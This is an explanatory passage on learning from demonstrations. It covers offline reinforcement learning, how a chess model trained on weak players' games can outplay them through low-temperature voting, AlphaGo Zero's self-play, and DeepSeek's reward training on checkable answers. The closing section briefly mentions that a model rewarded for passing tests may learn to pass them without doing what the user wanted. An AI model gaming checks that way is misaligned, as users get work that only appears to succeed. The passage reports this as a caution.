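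A learner that knows which attempts succeeded should, in principle, be able to ignore the bad parts of a recording. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do this by learning from recorded actions and their rewards, without further practice. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) reports that it can beat cloning even when all the data come from an expert, for instance when rewards are rare. On long tasks, offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data could even outperform cloning on expert data. Such a learner can benefit more from records of many different routes and how each turned out than from repeated examples of one good route.

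Mandlekar and colleagues had much less success with two methods of this type. The methods succeeded 50 percent and 5 percent of the time on the nut task with the single experienced operator's data, compared with 84 percent for the cloner with memory. One of the two did very well on recordings of a partly trained program lifting a cube, so the problem seems to be human data in particular. People act on habit and memory as well as on what is in front of them, and different people solve the same task in different ways. Whether rewards make up for a mediocre demonstrator therefore depends on the method and the source of the recordings.

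More recent experiments suggest that a demonstrator's score can be a poor guide to how much a learner will gain. In the 2025 experiment with blindfolded volunteers, robots performed better when they learned from people who took longer to insert the peg. In the 2026 study of a clinic's bookings, Gawas and colleagues found that policies learned from planners that considered several possible futures were better than those learned from planners that assumed only one. They also found that DAgger helped mainly when the expert had known in advance which patients would call. For the other experts, a single batch of recordings was enough, which is consistent with Foster and colleagues' favourable analysis of cloning.

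### How a copy can outplay its teachers

A model trained to copy demonstrators can sometimes outperform all of them without any rewards or extra knowledge. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500.

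A model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible move and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature setting, τ, controls how random the draw is. The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts its teachers would. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability that it plays the most likely move approaches 1. Lowering the temperature after training has the same effect as raising β in the Boltzmann model.

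At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a vote. Suppose there are ten legal moves in every position, one player knows all the best moves in openings and another knows all the best moves in endings, and each plays at random in the other's half of the game. Each finds the best move 55 percent of the time. In any position, one player always picks the best move and the other picks it one time in ten, so a model that has learned from both gives the best move a probability of 55 percent and every other move 5 percent. The model does no better than the two players at a temperature of 1, but it almost always picks the best move at a temperature near 0.

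This also works with a single teacher who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that plays at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher, because its average result equals the average of its teachers' results.

In the real games, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the lower temperature made a large difference. We would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

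A vote can't remove a mistake that most of the teachers make. If 60 percent of players fall for the same trap, a model that copies them falls for it 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature near 0. A model trained on the Candidate Masters who all missed the quicker checkmate would miss it too, however many of them it learned from. The vote succeeds when the best move is also the most common one. The same condition allows a Boltzmann learner to recover the right policy from an expert who makes mistakes.

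This may explain why the third model did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, which fits this explanation, but they could measure it only in common positions and compared only three groups. Both successful models reached about 1500, so the limit could also be what a small model can do without seeing the board. In either case, they say, the experiment shows a model removing errors and gives no evidence that it can find solutions that no human expert could find.

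### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go professionals shared some mistakes for decades, so a vote among them would have preserved those mistakes. AlphaGo shows how a program can overcome them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict 57 percent of their moves. The network then learned from winning and losing against earlier versions of itself, and went on to win more than 80 percent of its games against the version that had only copied people. AlphaGo combined such networks with a search through possible continuations.

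AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games and started by playing at random against itself. Before each move it searched ahead with the help of its network, and the search usually found a better move than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned by copying a demonstrator, its own search, which improved whenever the network did. The rules of Go provided the reward, so the program didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a good move. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

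AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so that score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. DeepMind tested that effect by training a network of the new design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

### Language models in 2026

Language models start out as behavioural cloners. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in writing by people of every skill level, using the error measure that Foster and colleagues analysed. They then usually train the models on demonstrations of good answers, written by people or stronger models, and on judgements of which answers are better.

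Developers can go beyond demonstrations when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an example in January 2025. It took a model that had learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question, the same kind of vote as in the chess experiment, raised the score to 86.7 percent.

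But the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore began training R1, the version it released, with a few thousand readable demonstrations. It also found that, once it had a strong demonstrator in R1, a smaller model learned more efficiently by copying R1's solutions than by being rewarded directly. The smaller model scored 72.6 percent on the same competition when it learned by copying, compared with 47 percent when it learned from rewards.

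In 2026, developers still combine demonstrations with training on checkable results. Demonstrations give a model a starting point, without which it might never find a correct answer and so get no reward to learn from. Training on checkable results can then make it better than the people it learned from, so in mathematics and programming the skill of human demonstrators no longer sets the limit. The quality of the check matters instead, since a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing what the user wanted. Other tasks, such as advising someone who has just lost a parent, have no test that a program can run. For these, developers still depend on examples and on judgements of what a good answer looks like, and the model can inherit any mistake shared by the people or models that provide them.
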